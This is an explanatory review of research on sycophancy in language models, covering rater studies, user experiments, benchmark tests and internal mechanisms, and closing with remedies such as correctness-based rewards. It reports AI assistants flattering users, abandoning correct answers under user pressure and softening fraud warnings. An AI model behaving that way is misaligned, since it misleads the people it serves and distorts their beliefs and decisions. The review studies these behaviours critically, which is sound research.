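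Some of the 25 points might reflect taste. Raters who see an official answer may assume their job is to pick it, even if they prefer another. A rater who can't tell which answer is right may pick the agreeable one because she slightly prefers agreement, then switch once she knows. Researchers could test for this by paying a third group to pick the true answer without showing it to them. If paid raters chose the wrong answer less often than unpaid ones, taste probably decided some of the uncertain cases, though payment may also make people think harder. Thaler also found that people trust welcome news too much, and seeing the truth would correct mistakes caused by wishful thinking as well as innocent ones.

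Researchers have mostly run something like the unaided half of this experiment, so their results need some interpretation.

### Raters with no opinion to defend

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. In each test, a user stated one of them and asked for a comment. One answer explained why the user was wrong, and the other argued that the user was right. To make the second answer convincing, the researchers generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five crowd workers without internet access then said which answer they preferred.

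The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Sharma and colleagues had sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty, using the probability that each was true according to Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. The workers hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves, so a preference for being agreed with gave them little reason to choose the agreeable answer. They might have sided with the user out of kindness, but it isn't obvious why they would be kinder on harder questions, whereas they would naturally make more mistakes. On the easiest ones, most workers presumably knew the truth already, much like raters who have seen the verified answer.

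Difficulty here depends on more than how hard a claim is to check, though. A misconception that a language model rates as plausible is probably one that many people share, and workers who shared it may have enjoyed seeing it confirmed. The false answers were also unusually persuasive. The one about the sun, for example, attributed its white appearance in NASA's images to camera filters. A worker who believed this may have been persuaded by the argument rather than by how well the conclusion fitted what she already thought. Conforming is rewarded only when that fit persuades her. Testing equally well-argued falsehoods that contradict common beliefs would show how much the fit matters.

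Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of sycophancy in choices raters had already made. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. They fitted a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from these features. It was right for about 71 percent of new pairs, roughly as often as a large reward model trained on the same data.

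Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of whether raters chose it. Raters also favored truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, but training can magnify a small advantage. In Shapira and colleagues' idealized training, favoring agreeable answers 56 percent of the time could raise the rate at which an assistant agrees with users' mistakes from 50 to 77 percent.

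The features include friendliness and empathy, so this analysis partly separates agreement from tone. It can't separate raters who like agreement from raters who mistake the agreeable answer for the true one, because it controls for GPT-4's judgment of truthfulness rather than the rater's. A rater who shares the user's false belief will choose the agreeable answer because it seems true to her, and her choice will be counted as a preference for agreement.

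### Enjoyment and trust

Researchers can better understand why people rate an answer highly by asking them separately whether they enjoyed it and whether they trusted it. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that measured both, in which 3,285 people discussed politics with chatbots. The researchers told some chatbots to validate the person's views and others to challenge them. People preferred the validating chatbots and considered them unbiased, but rated the challenging ones as highly biased.

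*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a third experiment that separated the effects of validation from those of one-sided facts. Some chatbots gave facts that supported or opposed the person's opinion, while others validated or disagreed without giving facts. Validation accounted for how much people enjoyed the conversation, and one-sided facts accounted for how much more extreme and certain their opinions became.

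This is good evidence that people enjoy validation for its own sake. But the bias ratings suggest that participants also made a mistaken inference. Someone who is confident that she is right about gun control will expect an unbiased source to agree with her. She has some reason to call the challenging chatbot biased, because it was instructed to question her no matter what she said, but she is wrong to think that the validating one is impartial.

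Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found similar mistakes about personal conflicts. In two of their experiments, about 1,600 people imagined themselves in a dilemma from an online forum whose members had judged the person who posted it to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what that person had done. In another experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Here is how much higher they rated the agreeable chatbot than the critical one, on a seven-point scale:

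| Rating | Advantage of the agreeable chatbot |
|---|---|
| Quality of the response | 0.46 |
| Trust in its capability | 0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | 0.45 |
| Willingness to use it again | 0.61 |

People seem to have treated the chatbot's agreement as information. They thought the chatbot more capable, and many called it "objective," "fair" or "honest." They also came away about one point more convinced that they had been in the right. If they had enjoyed the agreement without believing it, they might have wanted to use the chatbot again without thinking it more capable.

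However, the first three ratings rose by almost the same amount, which one would also expect if people in a good mood gave higher marks on every question. Paying people for correct judgments of the chatbot's accuracy would reduce this problem.

Tone doesn't easily explain the result. In one of the experiments with imagined dilemmas, Cheng and colleagues wrote each reply in both a warm, human-like style and a neutral, machine-like one. People rated the agreeable reply higher in quality, and style made no significant difference to that preference. Style mattered only for trust in the adviser's integrity, where agreement gained less trust if the reply was warm.

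A more serious problem is that every reply either endorsed the person or criticized them. The ratings could therefore reflect a dislike of criticism as much as a liking for agreement. (Cheng and colleagues did consider neutral replies, but found that people often took them as endorsements.)

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared an agreeable assistant with a neutral one in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying Over Time*. Both had the same instructions about tone, but a second step removed any validating language from the neutral assistant's answers. Among 391 people who discussed a personal situation, those with the agreeable assistant felt considerably more cared for and validated, but they didn't rate it significantly higher for practical advice and new perspectives.

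In another of their experiments, 500 people tried three unlabeled assistants, one agreeable, one neutral and one challenging, and chose which to continue with. A majority, 54.6 percent, chose the agreeable one. They tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say their chosen assistant gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging assistant mentioned objective advice more often.

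This preference seems to be a matter of taste, because people preferred the agreeable assistant even though it didn't seem better informed. But people can't always report their motives, as Chopra and colleagues' study of newsletter subscribers showed. In a three-week experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues also found that people rated conversations with the agreeable assistant as more helpful than those with the neutral one, though by "helpful" they may have partly meant comforting.

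Mistaken inference is also harder to detect when agreement is compared with a neutral answer. When the furniture chain's chief executive expected honest reports, a yes raised her rating of the consultant by about 3 points and a no lowered it by about 6. If a neutral report left that rating unchanged, a yes would differ from it by only about 3 points, compared with 9 between a yes and a no. This may help explain why agreement raised trust in an adviser's capability in Cheng and colleagues' experiments but did little for ratings of advice in Ibrahim and colleagues'.

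### Four versions of one assistant

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions. They told an "objective" version to put accuracy first, point out errors and hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. They told a mildly sycophantic version to affirm the user before gently raising any concerns, and a strongly sycophantic version never to say that the user was wrong.

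They first tested all four on standard sets of questions. Then 200 people discussed three policies with one of the versions: stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Afterward they rated the assistant on a five-point scale. The table shows each version's accuracy and how much higher people rated it than the objective version, after adjusting for other differences:

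| Version | Accuracy on neutral questions | Accuracy when a user keeps pushing a wrong answer | Respect, relative to objective | Satisfaction, relative to objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53% | 81.9% | – | – |
| Default | 54% | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 54% | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 54% | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The instructions hardly affected what the model could answer without pressure. Under pressure, the objective version was much more accurate than the default, yet people found it less respectful and less satisfying. They also trusted its information and reasoning 0.52 points less.

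However, these people discussed policy questions that have no verified answer, so they weren't choosing a wrong answer over a right one. The accuracy figures come from factual questions they never saw, so they couldn't have known that the assistant they liked least was the most likely to stand by a correct answer.

The lower ratings for satisfaction and trust fit both accounts. People who enjoy agreement will be less satisfied with an assistant that argues, and people who take agreement as a sign of good judgment will trust it less. The largest gap between the objective version and the default was in respect, which suggests that tone may have mattered too. The objective version had instructions to be direct and brief and to skip unnecessary praise, while the sycophantic ones were told to be warm. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of agreement and tone.

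Tone can raise or lower ratings. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had 877 people read conversations with chatbots and rate them, and found three components of sycophancy: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. People tended to think well of chatbots that seemed excited to talk, and badly of those that flattered excessively or seemed too eager to please. Uncritical agreement had no consistent effect. An assistant that skips praise and filler may therefore be rated lower for seeming bored. Enthusiasm may raise a very sycophantic assistant's ratings while obsequiousness lowers them, which could be one reason why Naveed and Fain's strongly sycophantic version was no more popular than the default.

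People's confidence in their own opinion fell in 13.9 percent of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6 percent with the default, although they were no more likely to change the opinion itself. If they had thought the objective version incompetent, its objections should have had little effect. Perhaps they took its arguments seriously and disliked the experience.

In a separate experiment, 198 people wrote two emails, one about receiving the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbors, then revised them with feedback from one of the four versions of the assistant. People who used the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with 9 for the default and 7 for the mildly sycophantic version. The final emails were about equally good, according to a language model that wasn't told which version had been used, so choosing the more agreeable assistant would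 not have made them noticeably worse. Candid criticism may have made little difference because the emails were easy to write.

### Experiments in which extra agreement didn't help

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found no demand for greater sycophancy. Each of their 1,510 American participants made ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger or how to estimate a tax bill. Most of the decisions affected participants' earnings. After saying which way they were leaning, participants either decided on their own or first talked to a chatbot. Some chatbots had ordinary instructions, and others were also instructed to help the person feel confident in their leaning.

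The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, since 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning. The extra instruction increased this to 77 percent. People rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on a five-point scale. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot for a later decision, a choice that took effect for a few of them. All three differences are small, and the last could fairly easily be due to chance.

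The result for enjoyment is the most informative because a person who likes agreement might enjoy a sycophantic chatbot more even while admitting it is less useful. These people enjoyed it slightly less. They did notice other improvements, rating GPT-5.2 as 0.18 points more useful than the older GPT-4o, and they were over 5 percentage points more likely to want to use it again.

Conlon and Schwardmann also found that advice from the ordinary chatbot drew people away from their initial leaning, even though it mostly supported that leaning. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82 percent had expected the opposite. On questions with a right answer, people made smaller errors after talking to the ordinary chatbot, probably because they learned from considerations they had overlooked. The more sycophantic chatbot didn't draw people away from their leaning on average. It made them even more certain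 that they had chosen well, but its agreement didn't improve their opinion of it.

An online experiment from 2024 found a much stronger reaction against sycophancy. Its 100 participants answered three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Half were given standard ChatGPT, and the others a version instructed to be sycophantic. For each question, they made a guess and then gave a final answer. They had to consult the chatbot before their final answer to the first question but could ignore it on the other two. Of the 50 people with standard ChatGPT, 47 used it and followed its answer every time, compared with 29 of the 50 with the sycophantic version. According to a questionnaire, trust in standard ChatGPT rose over the experiment, while trust in the sycophantic version fell.

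Half the people in each group learned the correct answer after each question. If they needed this feedback to see that agreement was a poor sign of accuracy, it should have affected their trust. Among those with the sycophantic chatbot, 13 of the 25 who saw the answers followed it throughout, compared with 16 of the 25 who didn't, a difference that could easily be chance with so few people. Following this chatbot was also weak evidence of trust, because it repeated people's own guesses and they only had to keep their answers. Of the 16 who followed it without seeing the correct answers, 15 said afterward that it wasn't reliable or accurate, and 12 said this was because it had agreed with them.

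These people had worked out that the chatbot would agree with whatever they said. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, a listener gives a speaker credit for agreeing only if she thinks he might have disagreed, so once people notice that a chatbot echoes every guess, its agreement no longer makes it look competent. But the sycophancy in this experiment was highly exaggerated. A chatbot that agreed with most guesses and corrected a few might have kept people's trust.

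### Stakes and checkability

These experiments seem to disagree about whether people like sycophantic AI, but they also compared it with different things:

| Experiment | Alternative to the agreeable assistant | Subject | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathje and colleagues | A challenging assistant | Politics | For the agreeable one |
| Cheng and colleagues | A critical assistant | Personal conflicts | For the agreeable one |
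| Ibrahim and colleagues | Neutral and challenging assistants | Personal advice | For the agreeable one |
| Naveed and Fain | An assistant that puts accuracy first | Policy | For the agreeable ones |
| Naveed and Fain | The default assistant | Policy | No clear difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | A typical assistant | 30 decisions, mostly for money | Slightly against the more agreeable one |
| 2024 trust experiment | Standard ChatGPT | Factual questions | Strongly against the agreeable one |

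People preferred an agreeable assistant to one that was neutral, critical or committed to accuracy, but not to an ordinary assistant, which already agrees a good deal. Naveed and Fain's default assistant sided with users' stated views between 72 and 80 percent of the time on three sets of questions where an unbiased assistant would do so about 50 percent of the time.

Approval may therefore rise with agreement up to a point and then level off or fall. The catering model predicts such a peak because its readers like agreement but dislike heavy slant. If companies have adjusted their assistants to suit users, as Conlon and Schwardmann suggest, ordinary assistants are probably near the peak, where a little more agreement would barely change ratings. Conlon and Schwardmann's results are therefore consistent with a taste for agreement that existing assistants already satisfy. As they note, the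 results show only that people don't want more sycophancy than they already get.

How easily people can check an answer probably matters too. Naveed and Fain's strongly sycophantic version and the chatbot in the 2024 experiment were both extremely flattering. People who discussed policy with Naveed and Fain's version were about as satisfied as people who used an ordinary assistant, but people who asked the 2024 chatbot about facts soon lost trust in it. Someone who knows she is guessing at a fact can see that an assistant that accepts any guess isn't helping her, but one that always takes her side on policy may just seem sensible. Sharma and colleagues' results also fit this explanation, since the crowd workers were better at choosing corrections when the misconceptions were easier.

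Stakes are harder to assess because there are two kinds. Money for being right should make people care more about accuracy, while pride should make them care more about agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had money at stake in most decisions, and few people take much pride in how they value a lottery ticket. They were also more eager to consult a chatbot about questions with a right answer than about moral ones, as one would expect from people looking for information. Cheng and colleagues' participants had no money at stake in the chatbot's accuracy, but those who discussed their own conflicts had good reason to want to hear that they had behaved well. Conlon and Schwardmann expect that sycophancy may have stronger effects where people's identity or self-image is involved.

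The topics that involve the most pride in these experiments are also among the hardest to check, so it is difficult to say whether pride or difficulty of checking matters more. Researchers could separate the two by asking people to rate feedback on their own quiz answers, which involve pride but are easy to check, and on a dispute between strangers, which is hard to check but involves little pride. If people preferred agreeable feedback on the quiz even after seeing the correct answers, that would be evidence that they like agreement for its own sake. If they preferred an adviser who shared their view of the strangers' dispute, they would more likely be mistaking agreement for good judgment.

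Cheng and colleagues already had most of what they needed for a version of the truth-shown experiment. The people who imagined themselves in a dilemma didn't know that the forum had judged them to be in the wrong. Telling half of them before they rated the replies would show how much of the agreeable reply's advantage remained. But a forum's verdict isn't a verified fact, and some people would reasonably disagree with it, so any remaining preference wouldn't be entirely a matter of taste.

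## What the behaviour of trained models shows

A rater who enjoys agreement and one who mistakes it for accuracy may choose the same answer to a question about furniture sales, but they should choose differently on other prompts. The first will probably also enjoy warm comments about a bad poem, while the second has no particular reason to reward them. If training passes these differences on to the model, its behavior could show which kind of rater had more influence.

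A model that conforms to appear competent should shift its answers toward what the user believes, and shift them more when it is unsure, because a poorly informed speaker has more reason to slant. A model that caters to the user's preferences should shift toward what the user likes or hopes for, and give praise that makes no factual claim. A shift toward the user's beliefs is weaker evidence for telling the two apart, because catering can also produce it when, as in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, readers enjoy having their beliefs confirmed.

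### A tentative answer and a favorite poem

Sharma and colleagues tested both kinds of cue on five assistants from 2023, using a set of tests called SycophancyEval. To test the effect of a user's beliefs, they asked factual questions and added a line in which the user suggested an answer but said he was really not sure. A wrong suggestion made every assistant less accurate, with the smallest drop for GPT-4 and the largest, up to 27 percent, for Meta's LLaMA 2. A correct suggestion tended to improve accuracy.

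"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested whether AI assistants cater to a user's preferences when they comment on math solutions, arguments and poems. In different prompts, the user said that he really liked the text, disliked it, had written it or had not written it. GPT-4 then judged whether the comments were more positive than those on the same text without such a statement. The assistants were often more positive about texts that the user liked or had written, and more negative about those he disliked.

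The two tests use different scales, so they can't show which cue is stronger. The preference cue also doesn't isolate preference, because someone who likes an argument probably thinks it is sound. "I wrote this" is a better cue because it is good evidence of what the user would like to hear but little evidence of a poem's quality.

Sharma and colleagues also tracked Claude 2 during reinforcement learning. As training went on, its comments leaned further toward users' preferences, while its tendency to adopt their tentative answers hardly changed. This suggests that the reward favored catering over conforming, but a third test fits that explanation less well. Users credited a famous poem to the wrong poet and asked for an analysis, and assistants that could identify the real poet often went along with the mistake. This habit also grew during training, although it involves accepting a false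 belief rather than catering to a preference. Perhaps raters catch a wrong answer more easily than an overgenerous comment or a mistake that nobody asked about.

### Hoping for an answer

It is more informative to keep the question the same and change only whether the user believes an answer or hopes for it. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, include such a comparison for two small open models. They used multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly on their own. Some users then stated or hinted at a belief, while others said things like "I really want the answer to be" a certain option. The table shows how often each model gave up its correct answer, with and without a system prompt warning it against sycophancy:

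| Model | Belief | Hope | Belief, with warning | Hope, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 58% | 22% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51% | 74% | 48% | 42% |

Users' hopes influenced both models at least as much as their beliefs did. A user's hope is not evidence about a scientific fact, so neither honest learning nor leaning toward the user's belief easily explains this. The warning also reduced the effect of hopes much more than the effect of beliefs, which suggests the models can treat the two differently.

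Some of the hopeful users came close to giving an order. One said "I'd be pleased if you said" a certain option, and the model could reply only with a letter, so a small model might have treated this as a request to pick that letter. The models tested are also far weaker than current assistants, so it would be useful to repeat the comparison on stronger ones, with users who mention a hope in passing.

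### When the model is unsure

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested whether uncertainty affects how current models respond to disagreement. They gave eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google 240 short moral stories and asked whether the narrator had acted wrongly. They measured uncertainty by asking each question 21 times and counting how often the model changed its verdict. Then they replayed a conversation in which the model had given its usual verdict and the user had stated the opposite one fairly confidently. The control was the same conversation without the user's statement.

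Across ten of the models, the user's opinion changed the verdict about 40 percentage points more often on stories where the model was unsure than on those where it always gave the same verdict. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its verdict 92 points more often than in the control on the ten stories where it was least sure, and 17.5 points more often on those where it had always given the same verdict. The user's opinion didn't change Claude Opus 5's verdicts on either group of stories.

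Conforming would produce this pattern, but almost any kind of pressure would have a similar effect. Suppose a user's opinion multiplies the odds of his preferred verdict by 7.4, whatever the story. If the model was evenly divided, the chance of that verdict rises from 50 to 88 percent. If the model was 99 percent sure of the opposite, it rises from 1 to 7 percent. The shift is more than six times as large in the first case, though the pressure is the same. A better test of conforming would be whether the odds themselves change by a larger factor when the model is unsure.

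The unanimous stories may be more revealing. They supplied about half of the total effect in the three models that users' opinions moved most, simply because there were so many of them. A speaker who slants only because his evidence is weak should rarely do so in such cases. But 21 matching verdicts don't prove that a model is certain, since one with a 10 percent chance of giving the other verdict each time would still be unanimous about one time in nine.

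### Is the model just learning from the user?

A model that shifts its answer toward the user's opinion may be treating that opinion as evidence, which is sensible if the user has relevant experience. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) try to separate this from sycophancy by changing who holds the opinion. They asked models for the probability of an outcome, such as how a negotiation would end or whether people in a given country would find an action acceptable. They did this once with no opinion attached, once with an opinion attributed to a third person with a randomly chosen first name, and once with the same opinion attributed to the user. Any extra shift in the last case is due to the opinion being the user's.

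Atwell and colleagues measure movement in log-odds. To make their averages easier to read, here is where they would take a model that started at 50 percent:

| Model | After a third person's opinion | After the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 58% | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52% | 54% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 65% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49% | 76% |

Most of GPT-4o mini's apparent sycophancy would have occurred no matter who held the opinion. The smallest Llama model's answers, however, followed the user's opinion but not a stranger's.

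BASIL also checks whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other. Suppose a model gives the furniture plan a 40 percent chance of success, and thinks a busy opening week is 60 percent likely if the plan is good and 30 percent likely if it is bad. After a busy opening week, Bayes' rule gives

*(0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.57*

If a model estimates a 57 percent chance of success without the user's opinion, and 70 percent when she says she expects success, her opinion has added 13 points of error. Atwell and colleagues found that users' opinions usually increased this error when a model had already overreacted to the evidence, and usually reduced it, though only by luck, when the model had underreacted.

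Both measures depend on assumptions about what the user knows. The first gives her opinion the same weight as a stranger's, and the second gives it none. If she is describing her own negotiation, her opinion may well deserve more weight than either measure gives it. Even if the model gives her opinion too much weight, BASIL doesn't show whether the model has learned to please her or to look competent to her.

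Shapira, Cheng and Orgad apply the learning account to four newer models, two from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5) and two from OpenAI (the Luna and Terra versions of GPT-5.6). They added a false claim to questions that the models could answer. The models followed the claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from an unnamed acquaintance. They followed it most often, by a wide margin, when it came from a textbook, an expert or another apparently reliable source. When the user and a reliable source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's answer. Catering only to the user's preferences should have produced the opposite result.

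The model that resisted the user more also resisted others more. In a test where half of the suggestions were correct, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 percent of the time and a reliable source's 27 percent of the time, compared with 78 and 98 percent for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 would score much better than Sonnet 5 on a benchmark that counted only how often a model gave in to the user, even though it also rejected good corrections.

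In another experiment, the researchers sometimes told the models that the user would see their answer and sometimes that only a private grader would. The user's false belief had about the same effect either way. This seems to count against both catering and conforming, since agreement that the user never sees can neither please the user nor make the model look competent to them. But the researchers also told the models every time that only correctness would affect their score, so the models had little to gain from pleasing the user even when the user would see the answer. A habit formed in training may also persist without an audience.

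Some models shift their forecasts more toward a skeptical user's view than toward a believer's. *CheatBench* (2026) includes seven forecasting questions, on subjects such as fusion power and a Mars landing, in which the user works in the field and is either a believer or a skeptic. Anthropic's Fable and Opus 5 and Google's Gemini moved 1 to 7 percent of the available distance toward a believer, but 22 to 34 percent toward a skeptic. From a forecast of 40 percent, moving 5 percent of the way toward a believer would give 43 percent, while moving 30 percent of the way toward a skeptic would give 28 percent. DeepSeek moved about halfway toward either. A simple preference for agreeing with the user would produce DeepSeek's pattern. The other models may treat an insider's doubts as better evidence than an insider's enthusiasm, or may have learned that caution sounds expert.

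### Agreement and praise inside the model

A model can praise a user without agreeing with them, or the reverse. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) looked for separate internal causes of the two behaviors. They compared a model's internal activity on examples with and without a behavior, and took the average difference as that behavior's "direction." Adding this direction to the model's internal activity as it runs should strengthen the behavior, and subtracting it should weaken it.

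"Sycophancy Is Not One Thing" reports different directions in models' internal activations for praise, for agreeing with false claims and for agreeing with true ones. In Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, the two kinds of agreement looked almost identical in the early layers and clearly different by the middle ones, while praise was separate throughout. Changing one behaviour left the others nearly unchanged, and the pattern held in several other models.

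This makes it possible for training to reward praise and agreement separately, which would be expected if they had different causes but doesn't show that they did. The two kinds of agreement differ only in whether the user is right, so their separate directions may just represent whether the claim is true. If so, the model may still represent a claim as false while endorsing it, which would be hard to explain as honest learning.

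Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found 1,000 connections, out of billions, that supported deference to users' beliefs in two small models, and set them to zero. Qwen then deferred to users' beliefs 29 percent of the time, down from 51, and to their hopes 36 percent of the time, down from 74. It also learned less from reliable sources. But the change did not consistently reduce overly positive feedback or excessive validation in either model. Deferring to users' beliefs and deferring to their hopes about an answer therefore seem to share some mechanisms, while flattering comments on their work seem to depend on something else.

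The relationship between agreement on facts and agreement on opinions may vary between models. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) found that the two were more unified in Google's Gemma-3-12B than in Llama-3.1-8B.

Behavioral tests also give conflicting results. Ye and colleagues point out that Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model on a benchmark that measures whether models give in to factual objections, but as the least sycophantic on one that measures social validation. In Huang and Zhang's experiment, a model's response to a user who stated the opposite verdict barely predicted its response to a user who merely questioned its answer. A single sycophancy score that averages over such different behaviors can't identify a mechanism.

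Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo, two researchers at MIT, distinguish numerical from verbal sycophancy, a division that is easier to apply to ordinary advice. As LaMontagne describes it in *AI Sycophancy*, numerical sycophancy moves an answer away from the facts and toward the user's belief. Verbal sycophancy is flattery, reassurance and tone, whatever the answer. A consultant who raises his profit forecast to match the chief executive's is being numerically sycophantic. If he instead praises her vision and then gives her the bad forecast, he is being verbally sycophantic. Verbal sycophancy naturally fits catering, but numerical sycophancy fits both catering and conforming to appear competent.

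Their experiment, which is still under way, varies how closely an AI's answers match people's own views and how warmly they are worded, then measures how much people rely on them. Changing one at a time would help to separate the mechanisms. If people relied more on a coldly worded forecast because it was close to their own, agreement would be making the assistant look competent. If warm wording alone increased reliance, people would be relying on the answers partly because they were pleasant, while believing it was because they were accurate.

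Some slant fits neither category because it involves no false numbers or flattery. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), 557 people tried to discover a rule about sets of three numbers, starting from 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all the numbers must be even. Someone who guesses "numbers that rise by two" will take 8, 10, 12 as confirmation and 2, 8, 14 as a correction, though both sets fit the rule.

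Only 5.9 percent of people who got their examples from ordinary GPT-5.1 found the rule, compared with 29.5 percent of those who saw random even numbers. People did about as badly with the ordinary model as with one instructed to confirm their guesses. They did no worse with a version that was told to validate them enthusiastically but given no instructions about examples (11.8 percent). The ordinary model's examples tended to fit users' beliefs, but it may not have chosen them to please users. People also tend to test a guess by looking for cases that fit it, and the model could have learned this habit from human writing.

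### Investors who want to hear yes

Someone who has fallen for an investment scam believes in it and hopes it will pay, so catering to their preferences and conforming to their beliefs to appear competent should each lead an adviser to play down the risks. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026) tested this in 3,360 conversations with seven models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek. The twelve investments ranged from index funds to outright frauds. Half the investors asked for an honest assessment, and the other half began enthusiastic about the investment. All then pressed the model over two more turns.

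Investors' enthusiasm did not weaken the models' first warnings. Warnings about frauds averaged 4.64 for enthusiastic investors and 4.57 for neutral ones, on a scale from 0 to 5. Later pressure had more effect, but mainly on certain models. After the second message, GPT-4o mini's warnings fell by 2.33 points, Llama's by 0.79 and GPT-4o's by 0.52, while Claude's and Gemini's became slightly stronger. Models reversed themselves and endorsed a fraud in only 9 of 3,350 observations.

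The kinds of pressure help to compare the mechanisms. Some investors expressed excitement or said they were committed, while others claimed to have done research or cited an authority. All five kinds weakened the warnings by nearly the same amount, although a model that was learning from the user, or trying to look competent to him, should have responded more to research than to excitement. The warnings also didn't reliably weaken more when the signs of fraud were subtler, although they should have if uncertainty made models give in.

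These results don't fit conforming very well, but they aren't good evidence of catering either, because most of the models hardly gave in to anything. Powdthavee suggests that developers train models to put avoiding harm ahead of pleasing the user, and this priority may determine their responses when a fraud is obvious. Investments that are merely unwise would be a better test for slant. Other financial research is also fairly reassuring. *The Price of Agreement* (2026) found that when users disputed a correct answer, AI agents that had looked up the evidence themselves showed only low to modest drops in accuracy.

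Powdthavee also put 1,201 people in the adviser's role. They endorsed 13 to 14 percent of the frauds before any pressure, while the models endorsed none. Under pressure, 16 to 26 percent of people said they had held back a warning, compared with at most 8 percent of the models' replies. The investors' initial enthusiasm made no significant difference to people either, so the human advisers' main problem was failing to recognize a fraud.

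### Two habits from one reward

A model's behaviour can show which cues it responds to, but not why raters rewarded those responses. One reward model may combine the choices of a rater who likes warmth with those of a rater who shares the user's mistake. An assistant trained on it could learn to praise poems because of the first rater and to repeat misconceptions because of the second.

A model can also learn to agree with users in cases where its raters' reason for rewarding agreement doesn't apply. People usually hope for what they also believe, as the investors did, so even if raters rewarded agreement only because they mistook it for accuracy, the model might learn to side with whatever the user seems to favor. It would then give in to someone who said "I really want the answer to be B," and a researcher would wrongly conclude that its raters enjoyed agreement. A researcher could just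 as easily make the opposite mistake, because raters who enjoy having their beliefs confirmed could produce a model that responds only to beliefs.

Researchers could learn more by changing the raters as well as the prompts. They could train two copies of the same model on the same pairs of answers, one with raters who had seen the verified facts and one with raters who hadn't. If only the second copy went along with users' false beliefs, it probably learned to do so from mistaken raters. If the first copy still favoured the answers users hoped for, the cause would more likely be what raters enjoy, or tendencies the model had before this training.

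## Choosing a remedy that fits the cause

A company that wants a less sycophantic assistant should first find out why its raters reward agreement, because a cure for one cause may do nothing about the other. It can work out what to try by asking three questions in order:

1. Does the user's question have an answer that someone can check?
2. Can raters see that answer before they judge the assistant's replies?
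3. If they see it, do they still prefer the reply that agrees with the user?

It is easy to look up whether furniture sales rose in Portugal last year. It will take five years to find out whether twenty new shops will make money. People may never all agree on whether the chief executive was unfair to a colleague.

If a program can check the answer, the company can score replies by correctness instead of by what raters like, and it hardly matters why raters prefer agreement. But many replies need a human judge because they explain, advise or console as well as state facts. For these, the company can show raters the facts and see whether they still prefer agreement. If the preference disappears, the raters were mistaking agreement for accuracy, and the company should keep showing them the facts. If it remains, they enjoy agreement, and the company has to give their choices less weight or deduct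 points for agreement.

| Finding | Remedy | If the diagnosis is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A program can check the answer | Score replies by correctness | Little harm, since raters' motives don't affect the score |
| Raters stop preferring agreement once they see the facts | Show all raters the facts | Raters who enjoy agreement keep rewarding it, and the company pays for fact-checking that changes nothing |
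| Raters still prefer agreement after seeing the facts | Give their choices less weight, or deduct points for agreement | If raters were only mistaken, the assistant also stops agreeing with users who are right |
| The answer arrives after raters have judged | Delay the rating, or simulate the outcome | Raters who enjoy agreement still reward it |
| No answer exists | Reward replies that stay the same whichever side the user takes | The assistant may ignore good arguments along with pressure |

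It is quite possible to misdiagnose the cause, because raters who pick the official answer in a test may go back to choosing agreeable replies in their ordinary work.

### Scoring replies by correctness

In training with *verifiable rewards*, a program awards a point if the model's final answer matches a known correct one, whether or not anyone likes the answer.

Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Euston*, used this method on a small open model to stop it from "proving" false theorems when a user asks for a proof. They collected mathematical statements from research papers, made a false copy of each, and gave the model a point whenever it correctly labeled a statement true or false. After training on 3,026 pairs, the model judged 200 true and 200 false statements that it hadn't seen before:

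| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| False statements it called false | 38% | 79% |
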